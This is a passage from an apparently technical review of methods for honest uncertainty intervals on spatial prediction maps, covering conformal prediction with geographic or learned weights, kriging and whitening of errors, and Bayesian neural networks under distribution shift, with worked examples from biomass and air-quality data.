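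The map-maker can't simply use the weighted 90% point, because the weights change with the place they are centred on. In an example by Guan, one common type of place has no errors, while each rarer type around it in predictor space has errors. The weights for a rare place fall mainly on the common type, so the threshold there is zero. Nominal 90% intervals would cover about 82% of true values with one predictor and 31% with ten.

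Guan adjusts the level to restore the guarantee. For any trial level, the method centres the weights on each of the m + 1 places in turn and checks whether that place's score is within the threshold those weights give. It uses the lowest level at which at least 90% of the places pass. This guarantees marginal coverage if the calibration data and the new place are independent draws from the same distribution. The method improves the fit of the intervals within a region, but its guarantee doesn't extend to a different region.

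In simulations with 1,000 calibration points and a nominal coverage of 95%, localisation reduced the average interval width from 2.77 to 2.27 in one setting where error size varied with the predictor. It gave no benefit where the errors were equally large everywhere. A small bandwidth followed local changes more closely but made more of the intervals infinite, up to 29% in one setting. On four public datasets, localisation narrowed absolute-error intervals, by about 40% on two Facebook datasets, but hardly changed intervals from conformalized quantile regression. Guan leaves open whether infinite intervals for poorly represented places are a drawback. On a map of a region with little data, they would at least mark where the calibration set has no useful information.

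### Weighting by geographic distance

Lou, Luo and Meng (2024), in *GeoConformal Prediction*, weight the calibration scores by distance on the ground instead of similarity between predictors. For each new place, they give nearer calibration points more weight, then take the weighted 90% point of the scores. They present distance as a stand-in for the likelihood ratio, arguing that nearby places tend to be alike.

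On house prices around Seattle, the method's nominal 90% intervals had 93.67% coverage. Intervals from bootstrapping, which refits the model to resampled data, had at most 81.00%. This is weak evidence for geographic weights in particular, because ordinary split conformal prediction would also have about 90% coverage if the test houses were a random share of the data. In simulations, coverage stayed above 86% even when the errors had almost no spatial pattern that the weights could capture.

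The proof assumes a local form of weighted exchangeability around the new place, so it doesn't show that distance weights correct for a change of region. The theorem also includes the new place when normalising the weights, but the algorithm divides only by the total weight of the calibration points, so its intervals are always finite.

Whether the new place's own weight is included matters most far from any measurements. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with a bandwidth of 50 kilometres, and the two nearest calibration plots are 300 and 310 kilometres away. Their raw weights are around one hundred-millionth, compared with 1 for the new place. Including the new place would make the interval infinite. If it is left out, the nearest plot gets 77% of the two plots' combined weight. The interval then depends on the errors at one or two distant plots, but looks like any other on the map.

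Another test by Lou and colleagues has a similar problem on a smaller scale. They mapped daily temperatures in Los Angeles County from 90 locations, using nine for calibration each day. On their example day, interval widths ranged from 0.3 to 1.5, while the ordinary method gave 1.15 everywhere. Nine equally weighted points are only just enough for a 90% interval. With distance weights, the new place would have more than a tenth of the total weight, so a 90% interval that included its weight would be infinitely wide at every station. A follow-up, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatial Prediction for Nonstationary Spatial Processes* (2026), addresses processes whose statistical behaviour changes across the map.

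### Learning from neighbouring errors

Jiang and Xie (2023), in *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression*, use a model to learn the weights. For each calibration point, they collect the signed errors at its nearest neighbours and train a quantile random forest to predict the percentiles of the point's error from them. At a new place, the forest estimates the range of likely errors from the errors at the nearest calibration points. The method adds the narrowest range with the required probability to the prediction, so the interval can shift to correct a local bias as well as change width.

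The preprint of *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* gives a bound on how far coverage can be from nominal. The bound assumes that the true errors follow the same distribution everywhere and that their dependence fades with distance, but it doesn't require exchangeability. It shrinks to zero as the data grow if the model's errors also approach the true noise. However, it is far too loose for ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 calibration points, it allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points even under the most favourable constants. The version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference adds a finite-sample guarantee of marginal coverage, but that guarantee requires spatial exchangeability.

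The method did well in tests on mobile internet performance data. In New Mexico, with 24,983 observations, its 90% intervals had 92.6% coverage and an average width of 211. The four alternatives, including Guan's method, had coverage of 88% to 90% and average widths of 266 to 296. In Georgia, the method's intervals had 90.6% coverage and were more than 20% narrower than those of the alternatives.

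Jiang and Xie split these data at random, so test points usually had calibration points nearby. In a region without measurements, the nearest calibration points would be outside the region, and their errors might be unrelated to the errors inside it. The table compares the methods in that situation.

| Method | Basis of the weights | Main condition for the guarantee | Result far from any calibration data |
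|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Likelihood ratio of the predictors | Same relation in both regions and a known ratio | Infinite interval if too few plots have similar predictors |
| Guan | Similarity of predictors | New place comes from the same distribution | Infinite interval if too few plots have similar predictors |
| Lou and colleagues | Distance on the ground | Local weighted exchangeability | Finite interval based on the nearest plots |
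| Jiang and Xie | Errors at the nearest calibration points | Exchangeability, or errors with the same distribution everywhere and fading dependence | Finite interval based on the nearest plots |

### Combining several regions

A map-maker may have data from several regions, each resembling a different part of the new one. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) trains and calibrates a separate model in each source region. For a new place, the method adds a small random change to the predictors and finds the source with the most training data around the altered values. It then uses that source's model and gives more weight to the source's calibration points with similar predictors. The random change makes it possible to prove coverage for a neighbourhood around the new place, whereas no useful guarantee exists for a single point.

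The new region can have a balance of land types that no mixture of the source regions would give, as long as each type occurs in at least one source and the relation between predictors and outcome is the same everywhere. The guarantee is approximate, and coverage can fall further below nominal where all the sources have little data. In the proof, a place has little data unless the neighbourhood around it contains a large share of at least one source's data. In one version, with five sources and 1,000 training points in the smallest, that share must be more than 27%.

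Hore and colleagues tested the method on satellite images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. The task was to identify the land use in each image from 62 classes, so the method produced a set of possible classes instead of an interval. Over 50 repetitions, sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the correct class 88.59% of the time, and the median set had about seven classes. Coverage was near or above 90% in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe, even though the sets there were larger.

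The test images came from the same five regions as the training and calibration images. The result therefore shows that the method can choose among regions it already has data for, which is useful for a global map with plots on every continent, but not how well the sets would perform on a continent without labelled images. To test that, the researchers would have to hold out each region in turn, including when training the shared network that extracts image features.

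### Errors in the estimated ratio

If the classifier is wrong, the weighted intervals have the right coverage for the mix of land implied by its estimated ratios, rather than the region's actual mix. Suppose the new region is 80% tall forest but the ratios imply 60%. The threshold is then about 42 tonnes instead of 46, and actual coverage is 87%, still much better than the 74% without weights. In general, the shortfall in coverage can't exceed the total variation distance between the actual and implied mixes, which is 20 percentage points here.

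Hore and colleagues point out that estimating the weights becomes harder as the number of predictors grows. Ploton and colleagues used 36 predictors in central Africa that together identified a pixel's location to within about 25 kilometres. A classifier with that much information could separate two regions almost perfectly. Nearly all the weight would then go to the new location, and the intervals would be infinite even if the model's errors were the same in both regions.

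The map-maker can avoid this by using fewer predictors in the classifier. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if two regions differ only because of one simple variable, the ratio for that variable is enough. For a biomass map, the variable might be forest type, whose share in each region is easy to estimate. This works only if, within each forest type, the other predictors have the same distribution in both regions.

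Statisticians have also developed *doubly robust* methods, which add a model of the scores. Let ĝ(q, x) be the estimated probability that the score at a place with predictors x is at most q, and let cᵢ(q) be 1 if the i-th calibration score is at most q and 0 otherwise. The method looks for the threshold q at which

average of ĝ(q, x) over the new region + Σ ŵ(xᵢ)[cᵢ(q) − ĝ(q, xᵢ)] / Σ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 − α.

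The first term is the coverage that the score model predicts in the new region, and the second corrects that prediction using the weighted calibration data. The correction averages zero if the score model is right, whatever the weights are, and it removes the score model's error if the weights are right.

When the weights and the score model are both slightly wrong, the error in coverage depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the weights again imply 60% tall forest instead of 80%, and the score model is right for short forest but five percentage points too optimistic for tall forest. Using the score model alone would lower coverage by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, and using the weights alone would lower it by about 3. The combined method lowers it by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. Unlike the guarantee with a known ratio, this protection is approximate and depends on having enough data to estimate both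 the weights and the score model.

In a related result, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that conformalized quantile regression can have close to nominal coverage without exchangeability if the model estimates the percentiles of the outcome accurately. The proof covers long time series whose statistical behaviour stays constant, so it can't be applied directly to moving a model between regions.

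### What weighting can't repair

Reweighting works only if the calibration region includes the kinds of environment found in the new region. If the new region has mangroves and the calibration region has none, the likelihood ratio for mangroves is infinite, and reweighting upland plots provides no information about errors in mangroves.

An estimated ratio can hide a lack of comparable calibration plots. In the airfoil experiment, the random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probability at 0.99, which limited the ratio to 99. If a map-maker used the same cap with 1,000 calibration plots whose ratios averaged 1, a mangrove pixel at the cap would have a weight of 99/1,099, or 9%. Because that is below 10%, the pixel would get a finite 90% interval even if none of the plots were comparable to it. Map-makers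 should check how many pixels reach the cap and compare them with the area of applicability.

Weighting also can't correct relation shift. In the proof, the product in brackets cancels only because p(y|x) is the same in both regions. The two imaginary worlds described earlier, which differ only in the wood density of the new region, have the same likelihood ratios, so weighting produces the same intervals in both. A doubly robust method would also fail, because its score model comes from the calibration region. In the world with denser wood, three or four random local plots would probably reveal the problem, because the offset of 75 tonnes is much larger than the scatter of 20. That is still too few plots for a finite 90% conformal interval.

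## Modelling the spatial dependence of errors

Neighbouring places tend to have similar errors, so a measured error helps to predict the error nearby. The map-maker can add the expected error to the prediction and use conformal prediction only for the remaining error. This narrows the intervals near measurements. Far from measurements it helps little, and whether the intervals keep their coverage there depends on how well the map-maker has modelled the dependence between errors.

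### Kriging

The standard way to predict a value from its neighbours is *kriging*, also known as Gaussian process regression. *Explaining and Connecting Kriging with Gaussian Process Regression* (Marinescu, 2024) traces it to the South African gold mines of around 1950. Danie Krige noticed that miners there overestimated sections of ore with rich samples and underestimated those with poor ones. He corrected this by moving each section's sample average toward the average for the whole mine. Georges Matheron later gave each sample a weight that depended on its location, and named the method after Krige.

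For a map, kriging can predict the model's error r = y − f(x), which is positive when the true value exceeds the prediction. The expected error at a new place is a weighted sum of the measured errors, with the weights chosen to minimise the expected squared difference from the actual error. If errors average zero, this gives

μ = kᵀΣ⁻¹r and ν = σ² − kᵀΣ⁻¹k.

Here r is the list of measured errors, Σ contains the covariances between them, and k contains their covariances with the error at the new place. The variance of a single error is σ². Given the measured errors, the error at the new place has expected value μ and variance ν. If errors are normally distributed, the 90% interval is f(x) + μ ± 1.645√ν.

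Suppose errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes per hectare. At one plot, the measured value is 30 tonnes above the prediction, and the error there has a correlation of 0.6 with the error at a new place. The expected error at the new place is 0.6 × 30 = 18 tonnes, and the remaining variance is 400 × (1 − 0.6²) = 256, a standard deviation of 16. If the map predicts 150 tonnes per hectare there, the 90% interval is 168 ± 26 instead of 150 ± 33.

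A second plot right beside the first reduces the uncertainty only slightly. If it also has a correlation of 0.6 with the new place, but 0.8 with the first plot, the standard deviation falls from 16 to 15.5. If it lies on the other side of the hectare, with the same correlation of 0.6 with the new place but only 0.4 with the first plot, the standard deviation falls to 13.9.

Far from all the plots, the covariances in k are close to zero, so μ is about 0, ν is about 400, and the interval returns to about 150 ± 33. If errors there actually have a standard deviation of 28 tonnes, coverage is 76%, the same as without kriging.

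The map-maker usually gets the covariances from a function in which the correlation between two errors depends only on the distance between their locations. Marinescu points out that the variance ν depends on these covariances but not on the measured values. With a fixed covariance function, three neighbours therefore give the same interval width whether their errors are 2, 3 and 5 tonnes or 60, −50 and 70 tonnes.

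The formulas also treat the covariance function as known, although the map-maker has to estimate it. According to *Spatial prediction variance estimation based on covariance penalty* (2014), this makes coverage fall below nominal, especially when measurements are few and spatial dependence is weak. *A comparison between Bayesian and ordinary kriging based on validation criteria* (2023) describes one remedy, Bayesian kriging, which includes uncertainty about the variance and range of the dependence in the interval. Another remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.645 with one from a calibration set.

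### Global and local calibration

The global method of Mao and colleagues does this. In its split version, the map-maker trains the model on a fitting set and uses the fitting errors to krige the error at each calibration point. The score is

sᵢ = |rᵢ − μᵢ| / √νᵢ, with the interval f(x) + μ ± q√ν.

The original version avoids splitting the data by trying out candidate values for the new place and scoring every measurement against all the others.

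When locations are random, the coverage guarantee holds even if the covariance function is wrong. In one simulation with a strongly non-normal surface on a grid of 400 points, ordinary kriging intervals had 93.1% coverage and an average width of 44, compared with 89.5% and 34 for the global method.

The global method uses the same q everywhere, which is a problem if the distribution of errors varies across the map. Mao and colleagues also developed a local method that uses only the m nearest measurements, or gives all measurements weights that decline with distance. Its coverage is only approximate, but they proved that it comes within a term of order 1/m of the nominal level as measurements become denser around the new place. In a small enough neighbourhood, the smooth part of the surface is almost constant and the remaining noise is independent, so the scores are nearly exchangeable.

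In their simulations, the local method's coverage rose when the data were denser. On a surface where the spatial dependence grew stronger from west to east, it was 87.8% with 400 grid points and 89.5% with 1,600. They also tested the method on 1.7 million measurements of canopy height, with 10,000 random test locations. Its 90% intervals had 87.9% coverage, while kriging intervals had 96.6% but were almost twice as wide. Kriging's overall coverage was too high, but its misses were concentrated where canopy height varied most.

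A map-maker with 1.7 million measurements can ignore distant ones, but in a region with little data the nearest measurements may be few or far away. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) found that localised calibration tended to raise coverage where data were sparsest, but with longer intervals. The method was most useful where a single threshold clearly gave too little coverage.

### Sequential whitening

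In the split version of both methods, calibration errors help to set the multiplier but not to predict the error at the new place, even if the nearest plots are in the calibration set. Sen and Saha developed a method that uses them for both. The map-maker can't simply krige each calibration error from the whole calibration set, because each error would then predict itself perfectly. Sen and Saha instead put the errors in sequence:

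1. Train the model on the fitting set and estimate the covariance function from its errors there, using predictions from models that did not train on the point in question.
2. Put the calibration points in any order that doesn't depend on the measured values, with the new place last.
3. Krige each calibration error from the fitting errors and the calibration errors before it.
4. Subtract this expected error and divide by the predictive standard deviation: eᵢ = (rᵢ − μᵢ)/√νᵢ.
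5. Take the k-th smallest of |e₁|, …, |eₘ| as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉ as before.
6. Krige the error at the new place from all the measured errors, and use the interval f(x) + μ ± q√ν.

The name *whitening* refers to white noise, because the values eᵢ should be uncorrelated and equally variable. Suppose the first two calibration plots have errors of +30 and +27 tonnes and a correlation of 0.8, and the fitting plots are too far away to matter. With a standard deviation of 20, the first plot gets e₁ = 30/20 = 1.5. Given that error, the expected error at the second plot is 0.8 × 30 = 24, with a standard deviation of 12, so e₂ = (27 − 24)/12 = 0.25. Ordinary conformal prediction would count two large errors, even though the second is mostly predictable from the first.

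Coverage is exactly k/(m + 1), wherever the points lie, if the covariance is correct and the errors have an *elliptical* distribution. Elliptical distributions include the multivariate normal distribution and versions of it with heavier tails. Whitening such errors makes their joint distribution the same in every direction, so reordering the values does not change it. The whitened values are therefore exchangeable, and the rank argument applies.

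Whitening works with any arrangement of plots, but it is not distribution-free. It needs the right covariance and a symmetric error distribution, whereas ordinary conformal prediction works with any error distribution as long as the scores are exchangeable, which random sampling provides. Soil carbon is a difficult case for whitening because its errors are often skewed.

If errors were normally distributed with a known covariance, 1.645 would be the right multiplier and calibration would be unnecessary. Calibration helps when the tails are heavier, or when all the estimated covariances are too small by the same factor, because q then rises to compensate. It can't correct a covariance function that is right near the calibration plots but wrong at the new location.

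In the earlier example where each region has its own offset, calibrating in one region and predicting in another gave 84% coverage on average. Whitening with the correct covariance would restore 90% coverage, because it would account for the offset that all the calibration plots share. But one region provides only one offset, so the map-maker couldn't estimate from these plots how much offsets vary between regions.

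For normally distributed errors, Sen and Saha proved that coverage differs from nominal by at most

1/(m + 1) + ½√[Σ(ρⱼ − 1 − ln ρⱼ)],

where the ρⱼ are the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix of the whitened errors. All of them equal 1 if the covariance is correct. Suppose the only mistake is that the error at the new place has a standard deviation of 28 instead of 20. One eigenvalue is then 1.96, and with a large calibration set the bound allows a loss of 27 percentage points. The actual loss is 14. The map-maker can't calculate the bound in practice, because it depends on the true covariance.

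### When the calibration data are far away

If all the calibration plots lie in one distant valley and have exactly the same error, the threshold for ordinary conformal prediction is the size of that error, however many plots there are. If the error at the new place is independent but has the same distribution, its size is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, so nominal 90% intervals have 50% coverage.

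Sen and Saha's two-cluster simulation, described earlier, is a milder version of this, with strong but imperfect correlation within each cluster. When all the calibration points were in the distant cluster, the global method could still predict the error at the new place well, because the fitting points were nearby. But the fitting points gave almost no information about what the distant calibration errors had in common. The threshold was therefore sometimes far too low and sometimes far too high, and coverage fell below the nominal level.

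The local method didn't solve the problem. With strong localisation it gave infinite intervals, and with weak localisation it behaved like the global method. An intermediate setting raised coverage but widened the intervals, and it gave too much coverage in the arrangements where the global method already worked. Whitening removed the shared part of the calibration errors, so the new score was about equally likely to take any rank. However, this simulation used the true covariance.

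### Simulations with an estimated covariance

In their main simulations, Sen and Saha estimated the covariance from the data. They simulated 500 datasets for each design, with five test locations per dataset. Most datasets had 330 points for fitting and 166 for calibration.

With random locations and a random split, all the methods had close to 90% coverage. Whitened intervals were on average 35% narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction but only about 4% narrower than those from the global method, so nearly all the narrowing came from kriging. Whitening helped more when the calibration points were closer to the test locations than the fitting points were. In a design where the fitting points formed three tight clusters and the other points lay between them, whitened intervals were 29% narrower than the global method's.

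Three further designs were meant to make the nominal coverage harder to achieve. The *distant patch* design puts all the calibration points in a small disc far from the test locations. *Block holdout* removes all points except the test locations from the quarter of the map that contains them. In the *varying range* design, correlation falls with distance ten times as fast in the half of the map with the test locations as in the other half. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals, with their average width in brackets.

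| Design | Ordinary conformal | Global | Local | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant patch | 91.4% (3.34) | 85.0% (1.90) | 90.7% (infinite) | 90.8% (1.86) |
| Block holdout | 85.3% (3.05) | 87.0% (2.74) | 88.0% (2.89) | 87.3% (2.64) |
| Varying range | 86.6% (3.39) | 87.6% (2.39) | 90.2% (2.59) | 87.8% (2.29) |

Whitening worked well with the distant patch. The local method's 90.7% coverage is misleading because a quarter of its intervals were infinite and so always contained the true value. Its finite intervals contained the true value only 87.6% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction also reached 90% coverage, but its intervals were 80% wider than the whitened ones.

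When the range of spatial dependence differed between the two halves of the map, only the local method reached 90% coverage. It gave more weight to calibration points near the test locations, and most of those points had the same range of dependence as the test locations. The whitening method fitted a single covariance function to the whole map, and that function was wrong in both halves.

Block holdout is the closest of the three to a region without measurements, and every method had too little coverage. The estimated covariance function had the right form here, but small errors in its range affected the test locations differently. Calibration points had fitting points nearby and the test locations did not, so the calibration scores didn't fully reflect the errors farther away. Coverage losses were only two to five percentage points, but the simulated surface had the same statistical behaviour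 everywhere, whereas a real region can also differ in how the predictors relate to the outcome.

The local method's results depend on how quickly its weights decline with distance. The usual procedure is to choose the setting that works best on the calibration points, but Sen and Saha used a fixed setting because this procedure could fail badly. With the distant patch, it led to such strong localisation that every interval was infinite.

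### Fine particles in the United States

Sen and Saha also tested the four methods on the annual average concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) in 2022 at 723 monitors, 720 in the contiguous United States and three in Mexico. A random forest predicted the concentrations from elevation, land use, wind speed, population density and whether each monitor's surroundings were urban, suburban or rural.

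These predictors explained little of the variation (R² = 0.23), but conditions were good for kriging the errors. Spatial dependence accounted for 67% of the errors' variance and extended about 460 kilometres, and a typical monitor had 69 others within that distance.

The researchers first divided the monitors into 20 random folds and predicted each fold from the rest. They then held out each of 49 state-level regions in turn, so neither the fitting nor the calibration set included monitors from that region. In both tests, they used two-thirds of the remaining monitors for fitting and one-third for calibration. Widths in the table are in micrograms per cubic metre.

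| Method | Coverage, random folds | Width, random folds | Coverage, held-out states | Width, held-out states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 88.7% | 5.16 | 87.3% | 5.23 |
| Local | 89.2% | 5.07 | 87.3% | 5.10 |
| Whitened | 89.8% | 4.85 | 87.9% | 5.13 |

In random folds, whitened intervals were 18% narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction, which implies that the ordinary intervals had an average width of about 5.9. In held-out states, all four methods, including ordinary conformal prediction, had less than 90% coverage. Whitening also lost its advantage there, with almost the same results as the local method.

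In the random folds, the global and local methods had the narrowest intervals for the fifth of monitors with the nearest neighbours, but their coverage there was seven to eight percentage points below nominal. Their intervals widened with distance, and for the most isolated fifth of monitors they were as wide as the ordinary intervals. Whitened intervals were still 8–10% narrower than the ordinary ones for that fifth.

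Coverage averaged 87.9% in held-out states but varied widely between them. Sen and Saha examined the 19 regions with at least 16 monitors. Whitened intervals had an average coverage of 74% in the six worst regions. Coverage of 98% in the seven best raised the average across all 19 to about 88%.

### The relative predictive scale

Sen and Saha propose a way to tell such regions apart with a few local measurements. The map-maker treats each local measurement as a new place, kriges its error from the fitting and calibration data, and divides the remaining error by its predictive standard deviation. With n local measurements, this gives whitened errors e₁, …, eₙ. The *relative predictive scale* is

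κ = 1.645 × √[(e₁² + … + eₙ²)/n] / q

for 90% intervals, where q is the threshold from the calibration set. It compares the typical size of the local errors with the size that the intervals allow for. The estimated coverage in the region is

2Φ(1.645/κ) − 1,

which is 90% when κ is 1 and lower when κ is larger.

In the running example, the intervals allow for a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, but errors in the new region have a standard deviation of 28. If kriging can't predict any of the error and q is 1.645, κ is 28/20 = 1.4 and the estimated coverage is 76%, which is correct. An offset also increases κ. With a standard deviation of 20 and an offset of 15, the root-mean-square error is 25, so κ is 1.25 and the estimated coverage is 81%. κ doesn't show the direction of the offset, so the map-maker should also check the average local error.

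To test the scale, the researchers randomly split the monitors in each of the 19 held-out regions in half. They calculated κ from one half and measured coverage in the other, then averaged the results over 20 such splits. This table groups the regions by κ.

| Regions | Average κ | Estimated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with the lowest κ | 0.60 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| 6 in the middle | 0.93 | 91.5% | 90.9% |
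| 6 with the highest κ | 1.38 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

Regions with higher κ tended to have lower actual coverage, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 19 regions. The estimates were close to the actual figures, though slightly too optimistic in all three groups.

The test probably makes the scale look more reliable than it would be in a single survey. The two halves were separate in each division, but over 20 divisions nearly every monitor contributed to both κ and the measured coverage. In a region with a few unusually large errors, the same monitors would therefore help to raise κ and lower coverage.

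A map-maker would have only one set of local measurements. With eight measurements, as in the smallest regions tested, the estimate of κ has a standard error of about 25%, even if the errors are independent and normally distributed. A region with a true κ of 1 could easily give an estimate of 0.75 or 1.25, which correspond to coverage of 97% and 81%. Eight measurements are too few for a finite 90% conformal interval, but they can still provide a useful estimate of κ if we assume that the errors are normally distributed.

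The map-maker could also use κ to adjust the intervals, for instance by making them 38% wider where κ is 1.38. Sen and Saha leave a formal guarantee for such adjustments to future research.

The scale requires measured values from the region, though not the true covariance. In the simulations, the estimated coverage was within two percentage points of the actual coverage, but the researchers had 200 extra measurements from the area around the test locations. A country with no air monitors has no local errors to put into the formula, and a value of κ from a neighbouring country would be reliable only if the model's errors behaved the same way in both countries.

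## Bayesian neural networks and learned predictive distributions

A Bayesian neural network treats the model itself as uncertain, whereas kriging corrects a finished model's predictions with the errors measured nearby. Many networks can fit the same field plots about equally well, but their predictions may differ for forest that is unlike any of those plots. These differences set part of the interval's width, so in principle the intervals could widen in a region without measurements.

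### From a prior to an interval

An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers that determine how it combines the predictors. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over all the weights w. The map-maker starts with a *prior* p(w), usually a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the *posterior*:

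p(w|D) ∝ p(y₁|x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ|xₙ, w) × p(w).

Weights that fit the measurements well become more probable. The prediction for a new place is an average over all possible networks, with the more probable ones counting for more:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this *predictive distribution*.

If each network gives a prediction f_w(x) and a noise variance σ_w²(x), the total variance is

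average of σ_w²(x) + variance of f_w(x),

with both terms calculated over the posterior. The first term is noise and the second is ignorance. Suppose three equally probable networks predict 130, 150 and 170 tonnes per hectare, each with a noise standard deviation of 20 tonnes. The noise variance is 400 and the variance of the predictions is 267, so the combined standard deviation is about 26. The 90% interval is then roughly ±42 tonnes, compared with ±33 if the networks agreed.

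### Why intervals ought to widen away from data

Linear regression shows the intended behaviour. Suppose biomass rises in a straight line with canopy height, with a known noise standard deviation σ. If the prior puts no constraint on the line, the predictive variance at height x is

σ² [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where n is the number of plots and x̄ is their average height. The 1 is the noise, and the other two terms are ignorance about the line's level and slope. With σ = 20 tonnes and 50 plots whose heights average 20 metres with a standard deviation of 4, the 90% interval is ±33 tonnes at 20 metres and ±41 at 40 metres.

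The interval widens because the slope is uncertain, and this has little to do with whether anyone has measured tall forest. With 5,000 plots of the same heights, the interval at 40 metres shrinks to ±33 tonnes, although there are still no plots of that height. The narrower interval is correct if the relation is a straight line. If biomass rises faster with height in tall forest, the interval will be in the wrong place, and more plots in 20-metre forest won't reveal the problem.

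Bayesian neural networks can fit curves, but their intervals don't necessarily widen outside the training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As a predictor moves far beyond its training range, each unit eventually stays on or off, and the network's prediction continues in a straight line. The width of the interval then depends on how much the slopes differ between probable networks. If the units that respond to the predictor have all switched off, the predictions flatten and the interval stops widening. The noise term σ(x) doesn't necessarily grow either, because a network that has estimated it only in short forest has to extrapolate it to tall forest.

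*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that in a classical Bayesian network, model uncertainty comes entirely from the weights. The interval is therefore wider in an unfamiliar place only if networks with probable weights make different predictions there. If they all make the same mistake, the interval will be too narrow.

### Approximating the posterior

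Nobody can calculate the average over all networks exactly, so map-makers use approximations.

| Method | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Draws many sets of weights from the posterior | Little in theory, but short runs can miss parts of the posterior, and large networks take too long |
| Variational inference | Fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often a separate bell curve for each weight | Correlations between weights, and solutions far from the fitted one |
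| Laplace approximation | Trains an ordinary network, then fits a bell curve around its weights using the curvature of the training loss | Other solutions, and any lopsidedness in the posterior |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random units and repeats the prediction many times | Noise, unless the network also predicts it; the spread also depends on the chosen share of units to switch off |

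A network ensemble can also serve as a rough approximation to the posterior average.

Ignoring correlations between weights can greatly distort the estimated uncertainty. Suppose two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a prediction depends on their sum. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.95, but standard variational inference with independent weights would give 0.62, less than a third of the correct value. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025) notes that approximations based on bell curves usually misestimate uncertainty, especially for inputs unlike the training data.

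Better sampling doesn't necessarily solve this. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested networks on parts of the data space missing from training. For wide networks, sampling with ReLU units gave smaller errors than variational inference with independent weights, but its uncertainty estimates became overconfident.

### Predictors that never vary in training

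Accurate sampling can make predictions worse in new conditions. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares a sampled Bayesian network with a conventional network, which uses only the single most probable set of weights, at classifying small photographs. The Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

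They traced the problem to input directions that never vary in training. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. A weight on such a pixel multiplies zero, so it doesn't affect how well the network fits the training data, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The conventional network sets the weight to zero, the prior's most probable value. The Bayesian network draws it at random, which harms predictions only when a test image has a bright corner.

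The same could happen on a biomass map. Suppose snow cover is a predictor, but no training plot has any snow. If the prior for a weight on snow has a standard deviation of 1, a new place with a snow value of 2 adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 to a unit's input. In a linear model, these amounts would average to zero, so the interval would widen but the central prediction would not change. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input. If its input would otherwise be zero, its average output rises from 0 to 0.8, so the central prediction can shift as well.

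Izmailov and colleagues proved that this applies to any fixed linear combination of inputs. In one mountain range, temperature might fall by exactly 6.5 degrees for every kilometre of elevation. Both predictors vary there, but one combination of them is constant, so the training data contain no information about its weight. A region at another latitude can have a different temperature at the same elevation, and the weight then affects predictions. The problem can also arise by chance when there are very few training points, as is common in field surveys.

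Their experiments support this explanation. When they added noise to the digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, the Bayesian network's accuracy fell sharply and the conventional network's hardly changed. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most. In another test, they trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and used them to read photographs of house numbers. The Bayesian versions were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the conventional one.

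Dropout, many variational methods and ensembles largely avoid the problem because they are closely related to conventional training. Sampling was also so slow that the researchers could test only small networks, and even those took several hours on eight graphics processors.

These experiments measured how often the networks chose the right class, so they don't show how the coverage of intervals on a map would change. Random weights on snow would make the central prediction worse, but they would also widen the interval in a place where the effect of snow is unknown, so coverage could rise or fall.

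### Attempts at a repair

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that depends on how much the inputs vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the first layer's weights have the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Directions that hardly vary in training then get weights close to zero. This made the Bayesian networks much more accurate on shifted images, often about as accurate as ensembles, though it didn't remove the problem entirely. On the biomass map, this prior would make the network almost ignore snow. The central prediction would be more stable, but the interval would no longer widen in snowy forest.

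*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* uses a prior that adapts to the location being predicted, so uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data. The method was more accurate and better calibrated than existing methods on real and synthetic data with covariate shift. Because the prior depends only on the predictors, it can't detect relation shift, a change in how the predictors relate to the outcome.

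Whether Bayesian averaging generally helps under distribution shift is still unsettled, according to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which compares nine approximations for classifying sleep stages. It cites earlier evidence that a more accurate posterior does not necessarily make a network more robust, and that adding detail to the posterior around each ensemble member can improve performance on unfamiliar data but reduce it on familiar data.

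### When a Bayesian interval keeps its promise

A *credible interval* is a range that has a stated probability, such as 90%, of containing the value, given the data, the model and the prior. If someone repeatedly drew weights from the prior, generated data from the resulting network, and calculated a 90% interval for a new value, the intervals would contain the new value 90% of the time. This coverage isn't guaranteed on real data, because the true relation between predictors and biomass may be one that the model can't represent or that the prior makes very improbable.

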